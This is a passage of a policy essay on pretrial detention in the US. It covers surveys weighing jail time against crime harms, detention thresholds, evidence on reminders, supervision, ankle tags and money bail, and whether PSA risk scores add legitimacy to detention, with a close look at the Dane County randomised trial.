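Stevenson and Mayson ran an online survey in which people compared time in jail with being the victim of a crime. Respondents first listed what would be hard about each, so that they would have both experiences in mind. They then chose, for example, between spending a month in jail and being the victim of a burglary. If they chose the month in jail, the next question raised it to a year. After a few such choices, they said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the burglary. Stevenson and Mayson repeated this for robbery and for a serious, non-sexual assault.

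The respondents had to imagine both harms happening to themselves. Stevenson explains in the podcast that if the questions had been about George going to jail and Maria being burgled, people would have assumed that George had done something bad and cared less about him. Comparing the harms directly also avoids the problem with valuing them in money, which is that a rich person can offer far more than a poor one to avoid the same burglary.

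The median respondent thought that one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. But opinions varied enormously, and *Visualizing Relative Harm and Detention* (Carter, 2021) reproduces the spread of answers.

| Respondent's place in the ranking | Burglary | Robbery | Serious assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 day |
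| 25th percentile | 5 hours | 6 hours | 5 days |
| Median | 1 day | 3 days | 1 month |
| 75th percentile | 1 week | 2 weeks | 6 months |
| 90th percentile | 2 months | 1 month | 3.5 years |

On the median answers, a month in jail is justified only if it prevents one serious assault, ten robberies or thirty burglaries. Dolan would need to be planning a robbery every three days to meet that standard. Jailing the high-risk COMPAS group for a month would do about 40 times as much harm as it prevented, even if every violent offence were as bad as a serious assault. The Appeal gives the example of someone with a 50 per cent chance of committing a serious assault within two weeks. A court could jail him for those two weeks, because detention would prevent, on average, one assault per month served. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing risk tool can identify people who meet this standard.

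#### Whose answer to use

That conclusion depends on using the median. A respondent at the 90th percentile would accept three and a half years in jail, or about 1,280 days, to avoid a serious assault. The threshold for a month's detention would then be 30 ÷ 1,280, or about 2.3 per cent, and the risk in the COMPAS group is just above that.

Someone who wants to minimise total harm might reasonably prefer the average answer to the median, since the median doesn't reflect how strongly people at the top of the range feel. The table doesn't include the average, but it does imply a minimum. A tenth of respondents gave answers of at least 3.5 years, which contributes about 128 days to the average. Adding the lowest possible answers for everyone else brings the minimum to more than five months. At five months, a month in jail would require a 20 per cent chance of a serious assault during that month.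 This is far lower than the median's 100 per cent, but still eight times the risk in the COMPAS group, so using the average doesn't justify detention based on a high-risk label.

#### Limits of the survey

People who have never experienced jail or crime may be bad at imagining them. But nearly a third of the respondents had been jailed or were close to someone who had, and another third had been crime victims or were close to one. The median answers in both groups were almost the same as the overall ones. This is reassuring, though the first group includes people who knew jail only through someone close to them.

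Bambauer and Roth (2021) independently used the same kind of question to study whether prison sentences are out of proportion to crimes. Inquest's *Choosing Freedom* compares their results with Stevenson and Mayson's. Bambauer and Roth found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, whereas Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference. If the difference is real, lawmakers would have to decide whether a threshold should reflect it. The four researchers also acknowledge that their method leaves out harm to families and neighbourhoods. Crime frightens people who are not its victims, while jail takes away parents and wages, and it is hard to say which omission matters more.

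The survey also leaves out murder, rape and domestic violence, the crimes lawmakers fear most. Stevenson and Mayson did not expect the method to work for these crimes, since almost everyone would accept a lifetime in jail to avoid being murdered. They say one could extend the method by assuming how bad such crimes are compared with the others. If being murdered is as bad as 40 years in jail, or 14,600 days, the threshold for 90 days of detention is only 0.6 per cent.

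This could make the test for detention much easier to meet. But in the New Mexico research that Slobogin cites, at most 0.2 per cent of people with the two highest scores faced a new charge for a first-degree violent felony. Even if every such charge had been for murder, preventing them would justify only about 29 days in jail for each person with those scores. A high score would still be a poor reason for a long detention, though a man who had bought a gun and threatened his wife could pose a risk far above 0.6 per cent.

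#### Counting the accused for less

The survey treats the accused and the victim as equals. Some people will reject it for that reason, but Stevenson and Mayson think the law requires equal treatment. If the state counted Dolan's suffering for less because he probably robbed someone, it would in effect be punishing him before his trial. They suspect that courts and the public discount the suffering of the accused anyway, partly because accused people are disproportionately poor and black or brown.

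Only a very large discount on detainees' suffering would justify current practice. On the median answers, the benefit of jailing the COMPAS group equals the harm only if a day of a detainee's suffering counts for a fortieth as much as a day of anyone else's. Few people would openly defend that ratio. Stevenson and Mayson concede that giving the accused's suffering full weight can seem unjust when the accused has credibly threatened a particular person. A discount in that case is easier to accept than one for everyone who faces a charge, because giving the two people equal weight would put the threatened person at risk.

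### Effects on pleas, work and later crime

The survey treats the harm of detention as the experience of being in jail. Researchers have also tried to measure what jail does to people's cases and lives. They cannot simply compare detained people with released people, because judges detain people who already seem more likely to offend or lose their jobs.

*The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) compares defendants whose cases were assigned more or less at random to strict or lenient bail judges. It finds that detention makes a conviction more likely, mainly because more people plead guilty. Detention reduces missed hearings and crime before trial, but has no detectable net effect on future crime. A likely explanation is that it prevents some crimes while people are in jail and leads to others after their release.

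Dobbie and Yang (2021) report that detention made people nearly 10 percentage points less likely to have a job in the formal economy. They estimate that a person detained for just three days loses an average of $29,000 over a working life. These results apply to defendants about whom judges disagree. They are useful for setting a risk threshold because a small change in the threshold would affect those defendants. They are much less informative about defendants whom every judge would detain.

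*Distortion of Justice* (Stevenson, 2016) used a similar method in Philadelphia and estimated that detention raised the chance of conviction by 6.6 percentage points, from an average of 50 per cent. Nearly all of the increase came from people who pleaded guilty but would otherwise have been acquitted, entered a diversion programme or had their charges dropped. Detention also added an average of 140 days to their sentences. Some of that time may overlap with time already served, but if half of it is extra, a 90-day detention amounts to 160 days in custody, and the threshold for preventing a robbery rises from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent.

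#### Studies since 2024

A newer study, *Locked up and awaiting trial* (DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque, 2025), suggests that jail can also cause the behaviour it is meant to prevent. It compared people held for more than a week with people held for a day or less, in three jail systems in two states. According to APPR's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2025*, the longer stay raised the odds of a missed hearing or new arrest by roughly 50 per cent, and the odds of a conviction by 36 per cent. A 50 per cent rise in the odds would raise a 20 per cent chance to about 27 per cent.

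This appears to contradict the finding that detention reduces missed hearings. Both could be true if people who stay in jail until their trial cannot miss court, while people who leave after a week or two have lost a job or a home and find it harder to attend. The methods also differ. DeMichele and colleagues compared each group's behaviour before and after the charge. This accounts for lasting differences between the groups, but not for a new problem, such as a drug relapse, that led both to a longer stay and to the next arrest.

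Nam-Sonenstein (2024), in *Research roundup*, goes too far in concluding from such work that detention is "demonstrably ineffective" at preventing crime and missed hearings, given what Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found about the period before trial. The conclusion also overlooks differences between defendants, which two New York studies listed in Prison Policy Initiative's *Pretrial detention* show. In New York City, 57 per cent of people released under the state's bail reform were arrested again within 50 months, compared with 66 per cent of the comparison group. For violent felonies the figures were 20 and 25 per cent. But a 2024 study of the suburbs and upstate regions found that the reform tended to increase reoffending among people who faced serious charges and had recent criminal histories, and to reduce it among people with lesser charges and little or no recent record.

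These studies are only indirect evidence about jail, because they measured the effect of limiting bail, and some people would have paid bail and gone home. If the pattern holds for jail itself, detaining people with minor charges and clean records may cause more crime than it prevents. The left side of the harm-balancing test would then be negative, and no threshold could justify jailing them to prevent crime. For people with serious charges and recent records, detention may prevent crime on balance, so the height of the threshold matters.

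APPR's *Pretrial Research in 2025 Covers Broad Array of System Practices* describes a review of detention requests in Albuquerque. Prosecutors later dropped the charges in 37 per cent of the cases where they had persuaded judges to detain someone as dangerous. By then the accused had spent a median of 120 days in jail. A dropped charge doesn't prove innocence, since witnesses sometimes refuse to testify, but without a conviction there is no sentence from which the court could deduct the time spent in jail.

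### A minimum risk for each person

The harm-balancing test can permit the state to jail people who are each very unlikely to kill anyone, which many people will find disturbing. Suppose that 100 defendants each have a 1 per cent chance of killing someone in the next 90 days. Jailing all of them for those 90 days would take away 9,000 days of liberty, or about 25 years, and should save one life. If a death is as bad as 40 years in jail, the test permits the state to jail all 100.

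On a rights-based view, the state has to justify jail to each of the 100 people individually, however large their combined risk. Each can point out that he is 99 per cent likely to hurt nobody, and the danger from the other 99 is not a reason to lock him up. If combined risk were enough, the state could justify jailing almost anyone by finding enough people like him. This view therefore requires a high probability that the person detained would otherwise do serious harm.

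A supporter of the test can reply that somebody will die if all 100 go free, and that her death matters more than 90 days of anyone's liberty. This is a serious reply, but nobody knows before the killing who she is, and jailing any one defendant brings only a very small reduction in risk, spread over everyone he might meet. His own loss is certain and heavy. It seems unfair to make him bear it for so slight an improvement in everyone else's safety, unless we are willing to treat his liberty as just one item in a total of gains and losses.

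Stevenson and Mayson anticipate the objection that the state should never jail responsible people just to prevent crime. They answer that governments routinely do so and that the Supreme Court allows it. This shows that the practice is legal but doesn't show that it is right, and they say they take the law as given without endorsing it. In practice, the two approaches mostly lead to the same result, because the survey already rules out nearly all detention based on risk scores. They differ when the feared harm is terrible but unlikely.

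To set the minimum risk for detention, Slobogin starts from arrest, for which the police need probable cause. In one survey, judges put this at about 45 per cent certainty on average. He argues that months of detention should require a level of risk approaching that. He also cites a survey whose participants would not permit detention below a 60 per cent chance of reoffending. The public may be somewhat less demanding when asked directly about release. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Americans Favor Expanded Pretrial Release, Limited Use of Jail* (2018) surveyed 1,215 people, and Slobogin reports that 66 per cent would release someone with a 30 per cent chance of arrest before trial.

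The comparison with arrest is a sensible starting point, but it probably sets the minimum too low. An arrest may mean a night in jail, and months of detention should surely require more. The comparison also ignores how serious the predicted crime is. A 45 per cent chance that Dolan will shoplift would meet the minimum but come nowhere near justifying jail.

In other cases, a minimum of 45 per cent looks much too high. A man who has told his former partner he will kill her, and has gone out to buy a gun, might have a 20 per cent chance of killing her this week. Very few people would release him because he was 25 points below the minimum. The best explanation is that his threat and preparations give the state a reason to act against him in particular, so his detention doesn't depend on adding his risk to anyone else's. A lower minimum seems fair for someone like him, with the high one kept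 for people who have only a score against them.

Lawmakers can use Mayson's parity argument to check any minimum they propose. If they would not jail Carl Webb, who has threatened nobody, at a 20 per cent risk, they should explain why that risk is enough to jail Dolan.

### Slobogin's case for an explicit threshold

Slobogin argues that an explicit numerical threshold would sharply reduce detention, though some opponents of detention may be reluctant to set one because doing so seems to concede that the state may jail people on a forecast. He doubts that Americans will accept abolishing detention, and proposes that courts should normally detain only people whom a well-validated tool classes as high risk. A judge could depart from the tool's result only on extremely persuasive evidence, such as a threat to kill a wife, which would favor detention, or a new job and a car for someone who had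 previously missed court, which would favor release.

He draws on a study of Cook County, in which the PSA classed 7 per cent of arrested people as high risk for missing court and 8 per cent as high risk for violent crime. Detaining only these people would limit detention to about 15 per cent of those arrested, even if no one was in both groups. Figures from 2,298 arrests in San Francisco suggest that judges detain more people when they are free to disagree with the tool.

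| | PSA recommended detention | Judges detained |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 17% | 65% |
| White | 24% | 58% |
| Hispanic | 9% | 52% |

If judges had followed the PSA, far fewer people in every group would have been in jail. Slobogin thinks the threshold has to bind judges, because they have strong reasons to drift back towards detention. Stevenson describes one of these reasons in the University of Virginia School of Law podcast. A judge may face bad press or even lose her job if someone she releases commits a serious crime, but nobody finds out which of the people she detained would have been harmless.

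However, Slobogin's proposal doesn't match his own argument about the right level of risk. In the New Mexico figures he cites, only about 29 per cent of people with the PSA's top score faced a new charge for any offence. That is below the 45 per cent he takes from arrest and less than half the 60 per cent in the survey. If he applied either number, hardly any PSA score would be high enough to justify detention, and a court could detain only people against whom the prosecutor had other evidence. His cut-off is better understood as a political compromise that would jail fewer people than judges do now.

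Lawmakers might also set an explicit threshold too low, perhaps at 2 per cent after a notorious murder. They would at least have to do so in public, and Dolan's lawyer could point out that the state was prepared to jail 49 people who would not commit the feared crime to stop one who would. A judge who jails the same 50 people one at a time, calling each high risk, is much harder to challenge.

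## Testing less restrictive measures and limiting the detention that remains

Even if the prosecutor shows that Ray Dolan is risky enough to detain, the judge should not jail him if a milder measure would deal with the risk. The federal Bail Reform Act requires judges to choose the least restrictive conditions that will "reasonably assure" the person's appearance and other people's safety. "Reasonably" matters because no curfew or weekly appointment removes a risk completely, and a judge who wanted certainty would always choose jail. A milder measure is adequate if it brings the risk below the level at which the law permits detention.

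The prosecutor should therefore explain what Dolan might do, how he would come to do it, and why each less restrictive measure would fail to prevent it. Prosecutors can easily skip explaining how he would come to do it, but it matters because a measure works only if it disrupts the way the harm would happen.

| Feared event | How it might happen | Milder step | Evidence that the step would fail |
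|---|---|---|---|
| Dolan misses a hearing | He mixes up the date | A text message the day before | He missed court after getting such messages |
| Dolan misses a hearing | He can't leave his shift | A hearing outside working hours | He missed hearings on his days off |
| Dolan leaves town | He moves in with a friend in another state | Weekly reporting | He stopped reporting in an earlier case |
| Dolan threatens the witness | He goes to the man's home | An order to stay away | He has already broken such an order |

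This rule also affects the harm-balancing test, which should count only the harm that detention would prevent and a milder measure would not. The loss of the trial was counted as 900 days in jail, so a 3 per cent chance that Dolan would vanish justified 27 days of detention. If weekly reporting halved that chance, jail could prevent only the remaining 1.5 per cent, which would justify 13 or 14 days.

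### Reminders and help with transport

In New York City, about 40 per cent of people summoned for offences such as drinking in public used to miss court, and each absence led to an arrest warrant. The old summons form gave the court date near the bottom and mentioned the warrant only on the back. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, tested a new form that put both on the front. Police officers generally switched forms when their old pads ran out, so the researchers could compare people who got an officer's last old forms with people who got the same officer's first new ones. The new form cut the rate of missed hearings from 47 per cent to about 41.

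They then ran a randomised trial with 23,243 people who had given the police a phone number. Of those who got no messages, 37.9 per cent missed court, compared with about 30 per cent of those who got texts seven days, three days and one day before the hearing. Texts that mentioned the warrant worked better than texts that only helped people plan the trip. But only 11 per cent of people had given a number, and courts don't usually detain anyone for these offences.

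*Tripping through Hoops* (Emanuel and Ho, 2022) found an even larger effect among more than 30,000 defendants, most of them in traffic cases. Text reminders cut missed hearings by 39 per cent, from a base rate of 21 per cent. The texts also told people they could reschedule. More people did so, and the court did not count rescheduling as a failure to appear.

*Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial most relevant to Dolan. It tested text-message reminders with 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, including people facing felony charges. Judges issued warrants over a missed first hearing for 12.1 per cent of clients without reminders and 9.7 per cent of those with them. The share who later went to jail over a missed hearing was 6.6 per cent without reminders and 5.2 per cent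 with them. The texts cost about 60 cents per defendant per case, and the results were similar for felonies and misdemeanours.

Of the five earlier trials that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list, two found clear reductions. The other three found changes that could have been due to chance, two of them reductions and one a small increase. A reduction of about a fifth seems a fair guess for a case like Dolan's, and would lower the 36 per cent rate for people with his score to about 29 per cent. Reminders are worth sending to everyone at that price, but most absences would still happen.

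Some defendants remember their court date but can't get to court. *Can transportation subsidies reduce failures to appear in criminal court?* (Brough, Freedman and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in Seattle in which defendants leaving jail on randomly chosen days received transit cards. The early cards held $15, and half ran out within 22 days, although the next hearing was on average 27 days away. Later cards gave free travel for two to three months. People used these nearly once a day, but 49 per cent still missed a pretrial hearing, the same share as in the comparison group.

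The pandemic ended the trial after only 468 people had taken part, too few to rule out a useful effect. For the longer pass, the results are compatible with a fall in absences of up to 15 percentage points. But Brough and colleagues calculate that preventing one absence would cost at least $900, even on the most hopeful reading of the whole trial. Free travel may be worth providing for other reasons, such as getting to work.

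### Supervision

Supervised release usually means regular meetings or phone calls with an officer. *Pursuing Pretrial Justice Through an Alternative to Bail* (Skemer, Redcross and Bloom, 2020) evaluated a New York City programme that let judges order supervision instead of setting bail. The programme substantially reduced money bail and detention while keeping court appearance rates high. This is good evidence that supervision can replace jail for some people, but it doesn't show that they needed supervision.

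In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Varying Intensities of Pretrial Supervision*, Valentine and Picard (2023) studied how much extra supervision helps by comparing people just above and just below risk-score cutoffs in two jurisdictions in the western United States. The two groups had almost the same risk, but those above a cutoff were recommended for more supervision, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff would show the effect of that supervision. There was no significant jump at any of the three cutoffs.

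| Recommendations compared | Attended every hearing | No new arrest within six months |
|---|---|---|
| None and low | 67% and 66% | 81% and 83% |
| Low and medium | 66% and 66% | 67% and 68% |
| Medium and high | About 60% in both | About 50% in both |

Low supervision meant reminders and a check-in after each hearing, while high supervision added three meetings a month. The comparison at the lowest cutoff is the weakest, because 59 per cent of the people recommended for no supervision got some anyway. The method also measures effects only near the cutoffs, so intensive supervision might still help people with very high scores.

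Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Monitoring Research Summary* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a wider set of studies. Supervision is associated with somewhat better court attendance but has no clear link with arrests, and its intensity doesn't seem to matter. In a randomised trial in Queens, New York, the research organisation MDRC found that remote supervision worked as well as a mix of remote and in-person meetings. If the judge wants Dolan to check in, she should let him do so by phone so that he doesn't have to miss a shift.

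### Electronic monitoring

An ankle tag restricts people much more than a phone call does. In Cook County, Illinois, people on electronic monitoring between 2013 and 2015 generally had to stay at home except at approved times. *Release, Detain, or Surveil?* (Rivera, 2022) used differences between bail judges to compare tags with both release and jail.

Compared with jail, tags led to more missed hearings and more minor charges before trial, as one would expect for people at home. But they did not increase crime once Rivera weighted each offence by its cost, and people on tags were less likely to end up in prison or jail after their case. Compared with ordinary release, tags reduced missed hearings but had no effect on serious new charges. They also led to new charges for breaking the tag's rules, such as "escape" from home. Under very generous assumptions, tagging the average defendant prevented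 less than $10,000 worth of crime, and Rivera could not rule out that the benefit was zero.

MDRC's *Rethinking Pretrial Release* reports less favourable results elsewhere. People on tags attended court about as often as similar people without them, and police arrested them more often, probably because officers could see more of their violations. So a tag is a reasonable substitute for jail, but there is much less reason to tag someone who could safely go home without one.

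### Money bail

Money bail is milder than detention only for people who can pay it. Ouss and Stevenson (2023), in *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?*, tested whether it makes those people behave better on release. In February 2018, Philadelphia's chief prosecutor stopped requesting money bail for 25 low-level offences, which made up nearly two thirds of cases. Release on a simple promise rose by 11 percentage points, but detention did not change, because most of the people affected would otherwise have paid a deposit of $500 or less, or accepted supervision. Ouss and Stevenson compared them with defendants whose charges were not on the list and found no detectable rise in missed hearings or crime. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out even small increases.

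Kentucky went further by introducing, between 2013 and 2017, automatic release without a judge for people with low risk scores who faced certain misdemeanour charges. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimates that this cut their time in detention by 43 per cent and raised missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points, with no clear effect on arrests. The group spent 26 fewer days in jail for each additional missed appearance, so the benefit far outweighed the harm if a missed appearance is only as bad as one day in jail.

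The two results probably differ because Kentucky's money bail had kept more people in jail, where they could not miss court. Albright finds that 47 per cent of the people who no longer had to pay got out within a day when they otherwise would not have, although the typical sum was only hundreds of dollars. Dolan is in a similar position. He would have needed a 10 per cent deposit, or $500, to get out on $5,000 bail in Philadelphia, and he has $400.

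Limiting money bail doesn't always reduce the number of people in jail by much. Connecticut passed a law in 2017 that ended it for most misdemeanours, but judges could still set it in domestic violence cases or if they found a significant risk. Whiting (2026), in *9 years after bail reform, pretrial detention rates remain the same*, reports that the Vera Institute counted an average of 3,600 people in detention before trial in 2019 and 3,500 in June 2026. These are head counts, although the title refers to rates. The average in 2016, before the law, was just under 4,000, so the number had fallen by only about an eighth by June 2026.

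Vera blames high bail and long stays. Connecticut's median bail is $50,000, compared with $5,000 in the other states Vera studied, and its median stay is 42 days. One person jailed for 180 days takes up as many bed-days as 60 people jailed for three days each, so a law that mostly releases people with minor charges may spare many of them a few days in jail and still leave the jail nearly as full.

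### How milder measures spread

Suppose a court releases 600 of every 1,000 defendants on a promise and jails the other 400. It then buys 200 ankle tags. If judges put all of them on people they would have jailed, the tags keep 200 people out of jail. If judges put half of them on people they would have released anyway, the tags keep only 100 people out of jail, and another 100 lose some of their freedom for no good reason. Some of those 100 will break the tag's rules and go to jail, which would not have happened without the tag.

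This is close to what happened in Cook County. Rivera says in Arnold Ventures' *Analyzing the Effects of Electronic Pretrial Monitoring* that about half the people judges put on electronic tags would otherwise have gone free. According to figures cited in Prison Policy Initiative's *Not an alternative*, 95 per cent of people who failed to complete electronic monitoring in Los Angeles County from 2015 to 2021 went back to jail for a technical violation. Supervision also grew rapidly in Illinois after the state created an agency to provide it.

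The rule of the least restrictive measure can encourage unnecessary tagging if judges apply it carelessly. A tag is milder than jail, so a judge who compares it only with jail will approve it every time. She should start from release on a promise and require evidence for each step up. Before ordering a tag, she would then need evidence that it would prevent something a text message would not, and she should also consider the risk that the tag itself will lead to Dolan being jailed.

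Risk scores can make the problem worse. When a release matrix lists monthly meetings beside a score of 4, a middling score becomes a reason for supervision, even if nobody has shown that the meetings help. A judge who would have sent Dolan home on his promise may now feel she has to justify ignoring the recommendation. Judges may also add conditions when the matrix recommends none, as they did for people in Valentine and Picard's study.

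### Why a risk score cannot choose the measure

Suppose two men both score 4 on a risk tool that predicts missed hearings. One forgets dates, and the other hides from the court. A text message reminder will probably help the first man and do nothing for the second. They get the same score because the tool estimates how often people like them miss court, not what would make them attend.

Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017), in *Interventions over Predictions*, argue that risk tools are fundamentally limited because regression and most machine learning find factors that correlate with an outcome but need not cause it. In their example, heavy policing leads to more arrests and also makes people resent the police. Resentment would then predict arrest very well, but a course that eliminated it would not prevent any arrests, because the heavy policing would continue.

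To learn what a measure does, researchers must compare people who get it with similar people who don't, ideally by assigning it at random. The people who benefit most may not have the highest risk scores. Suppose reminders cut absences from 30 to 20 per cent in a medium-risk group, but only from 50 to 48 per cent in a high-risk group whose members are mostly avoiding the court. A court that sent reminders only to the high-risk group would miss most of the benefit. Valentine and Picard found that higher scores strongly predicted arrest, but that more supervision did not reduce arrests.

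A judge who may detain only people above a threshold of risk needs some estimate of that risk, so Barabas and colleagues go too far when they say that machine learning should not be used to predict risk at all. The estimate also shows the most that any measure could achieve, since nothing can prevent more than 5 absences among 100 people with a 5 per cent risk. But it doesn't show which measure would prevent them.

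R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026) recommends a separate needs assessment, which would record problems such as unstable housing, addiction or lack of transport. This would help the judge see why Dolan might miss court, but it would not prove that a particular remedy works. In the Seattle trial, free travel had no detectable benefit, even though lack of transport had looked like an obvious cause of missed hearings.

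### What the state owes people it still detains

If every milder measure would fail and the judge detains Dolan, her reasons may not last until his trial. For example, if she jails him because he threatened the witness, that reason is gone once the witness has testified. A court should therefore review the detention at regular intervals, and the prosecutor should have to justify it again each time. If Dolan had to prove that something had changed, the first decision would become a presumption against him.

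Even with regular reviews, detention needs a final time limit, because a court can keep finding that the risk continues while the prosecutor delays the case. The federal Speedy Trial Act generally requires a detained person's trial to begin within 90 days, but many kinds of delay don't count towards the 90 days. German law normally limits detention before a first judgment to six months, and a higher court has to approve anything longer.

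The conditions of custody should follow from its purpose. If the judge detains Dolan only because he might flee, the jail has no reason to stop him from phoning his sister. If he has threatened the witness, it may have a reason to monitor his calls, but not to give him worse food or less exercise. American constitutional law requires much less. In *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a federal jail in New York to put two detainees in rooms built for one and to strip-search them after visits, reasoning that these measures served the jail's legitimate needs.

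If a court convicts Dolan and sends him to prison, it should count the time he spent in jail toward his sentence. Otherwise he would lose more liberty than a man who committed the same crime but went home before trial. The same reasoning applies to strict home confinement. Illinois has expanded credit for time on electronic monitoring, although Chicago Appleseed's *The Impact of the Pretrial Fairness Act on Electronic Monitoring* reports that some judges give credit only for curfews of at least 12 hours a day.

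#### Compensation after acquittal

If the jury acquits Dolan, he gets no credit for the time he spent in jail, and he will have lost months to make other people safer. When the state takes a man's land to build a road, it pays him, even though the road is lawful and he did nothing wrong. It seems unfair to pay for land but not for three months in a cell. The public benefits from Dolan's detention, so it should share the burden by compensating him.

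Under a 1971 law, Germany compensates people it has detained before trial if a court acquits them or the case ends without a trial. The law covers lost wages and other financial losses, plus a flat sum for the loss of liberty, which lawmakers raised to €75 a day in 2020. Dolan would get €6,750 for 90 days, plus his lost warehouse pay. He would get nothing if he had caused his detention deliberately or through gross negligence, for instance by hiding from the police.

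The state would pay some guilty people, because an acquittal doesn't prove innocence. This is the most common objection. But if Dolan had to prove his innocence to be paid, the state would be treating him as a suspect after the trial had failed to convict him. The land comparison doesn't depend on his innocence either. The judge detained him as a precaution, not a punishment, so even if he was guilty, he gave up something for public safety. A guilty man who goes to prison, however, gets the time back as credit. This suggests that the state should also pay convicted people who don't go to prison, which German law generally does not do.

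A more practical worry is that prosecutors might press harder for guilty pleas to avoid paying compensation. This could do real harm, because detained people are already under pressure to plead guilty. Paying from a central fund instead of the prosecutor's budget would reduce the temptation, but it would also weaken one argument for compensation, that officials would detain fewer people if they had to bear the cost.

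Judges might also detain people more readily if they knew that the state would compensate those people afterwards. Compensation should therefore not affect the threshold for detention or the search for milder measures. The German flat rate of €75 a day would also fall far short of repairing the damage. Dobbie and Yang estimated that three days in detention led to an average loss of $29,000 over a working life, while the German rate would pay €225 for those three days.

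## Using a risk score in the hearing and judging whether it adds legitimacy

Suppose the clerk hands the judge a printout of Ray Dolan's PSA scores: 4 for the risk of missing a hearing, 2 for the risk of a new arrest, and no violence flag. The scores might change her mind, or she might cite them to support a decision she had already made. In either case, the scores may make her order easier for the public to accept and harder for Dolan to dispute.

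A detention order is legally legitimate if the law authorises it, morally legitimate if the state can justify it to the person it coerces, and socially legitimate if the public accepts it. An order can have one kind without another. Mexico's constitution authorises automatic detention for invoice fraud, but that gives a falsely accused trader no reason to accept months in a cell. A judge who releases an alleged murderer because the evidence is weak may act lawfully and rightly and still cause an outcry. Similarly, a risk score may make the public more comfortable with Dolan's detention without helping to justify it to him.

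### How a score could help

Scores usually have a small role in making an order lawful. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court commissioners hold the first hearings. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, they may use the PSA but need not follow its recommendations. A high score there gives a commissioner no additional power. Lawmakers can give scores a larger role. A 2018 California law, since repealed, required counties to use a validated tool. But the prosecutor would still have to prove everything else the law requires. If the judge must find that nothing short of jail would bring Dolan back to court, his score of 4 can't support that finding, because it doesn't show whether a text message reminder would be enough.

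The moral case for scores starts with consistency. If another man with exactly Dolan's record appeared before a stricter judge, the two judges might weigh the missed hearing differently, and one man might go home while the other went to jail. The PSA counts the missed hearing the same way for both men, so if both judges follow the scores, neither man can complain that he was unlucky in his judge.

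A published formula also lets the defence check part of the reasoning. Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020), in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, point out that a judge working without a score can choose which parts of her thinking to disclose. With a published formula, Dolan's lawyer can add up the points, notice that the clerk has counted a hearing the court cancelled, and ask for a correction, which he couldn't do with a judge's hunch. This advantage disappears if the company that makes the tool keeps the formula secret.

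Scores can also make release easier to defend in public. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County man accused of throwing his fiancée to the floor and punching her, who had also missed a court date. The prosecution wanted a $300 cash bond, but the commissioner, who called it "a close call," followed the PSA and released the man on his signature. If the man had attacked her again, the commissioner could have pointed to the score. That protection matters because a judge who fears bad press may jail people she believes are safe.

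The man later missed his morning sentencing hearing. He arrived that afternoon, blaming a mix-up over the time, and the judge cancelled the arrest warrant (Associated Press, 2019). A county judge told the news agency that some people treat risk assessment as a crystal ball that works.

### What accuracy cannot justify

Even a perfectly calibrated tool would not settle the main moral question, which is whether a given risk is enough to justify jailing a person. If it showed that Dolan and Carl Webb, who faces no charge, were each 30 per cent likely to rob someone in the next three months, the authority to detain Dolan would still have to come from something other than the score.

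Defenders of risk tools can accept all this and still say that if lawmakers have good reasons for allowing detention above a certain risk, an accurate score helps judges apply the rule to the right people. That is correct, but the score's value then depends on those reasons. If the threshold is indefensible, a more accurate score only helps judges apply it more precisely.

A number can also hide the choice of threshold. Dolan's lawyer can disagree with a judge who says openly that preventing a missed hearing justifies three months in jail. But if she says that the release matrix recommends detention, he seems to be arguing with science, even though the people who drew up the matrix may know no more than he does about how much loss of liberty a missed hearing justifies. Officials could avoid this by printing the rate and the threshold next to the score, so that everyone in court could see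 which part was prediction and which was policy.

Critics of risk tools also worry that efforts to improve the score will replace efforts to reduce detention. A county can spend years testing its tool, removing biased questions and training staff, and end up with a fairer score but just as many people in jail. Kentucky greatly reduced the time people with low scores spent in jail, but the law there made their release automatic. In most courts a score is only advice, so its benefits depend on what judges do with it.

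### The randomised trial in Dane County

Researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab and their colleagues tested this in the first randomised trial of the PSA, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. In even-numbered cases, the court received a printout with the scores, a recommendation and the facts behind them, while in odd-numbered cases it received no printout. Prosecutors couldn't predict the next number, so they couldn't steer a case into either group.

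In both groups the court had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defence lawyers sometimes added facts about the person's work, family and time in the county. The court then chose between a signature bond, which is a promise to return, and cash bail.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases, counting only each person's first arrest. The table uses the counts from its preprint (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

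| | Court did not see the PSA | Court saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Court was more lenient than the PSA | 195 | 162 |
| Court was harsher than the PSA | 89 | 70 |
| Released on a signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |

In Dane County, seeing the PSA raised the court's agreement with its recommendations by less than six percentage points. The court would have made the recommended decision in about 70 per cent of cases anyway, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that judges follow a tool. In a 2019 national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, 79 per cent of judges said they always or often decided in line with the recommendations, but many of those decisions might have been the same without a tool. The scores also didn't make the Dane County court more lenient or severe overall. It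 released the same number of people on signature bonds with and without the scores, though not always the same kinds of people.

#### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

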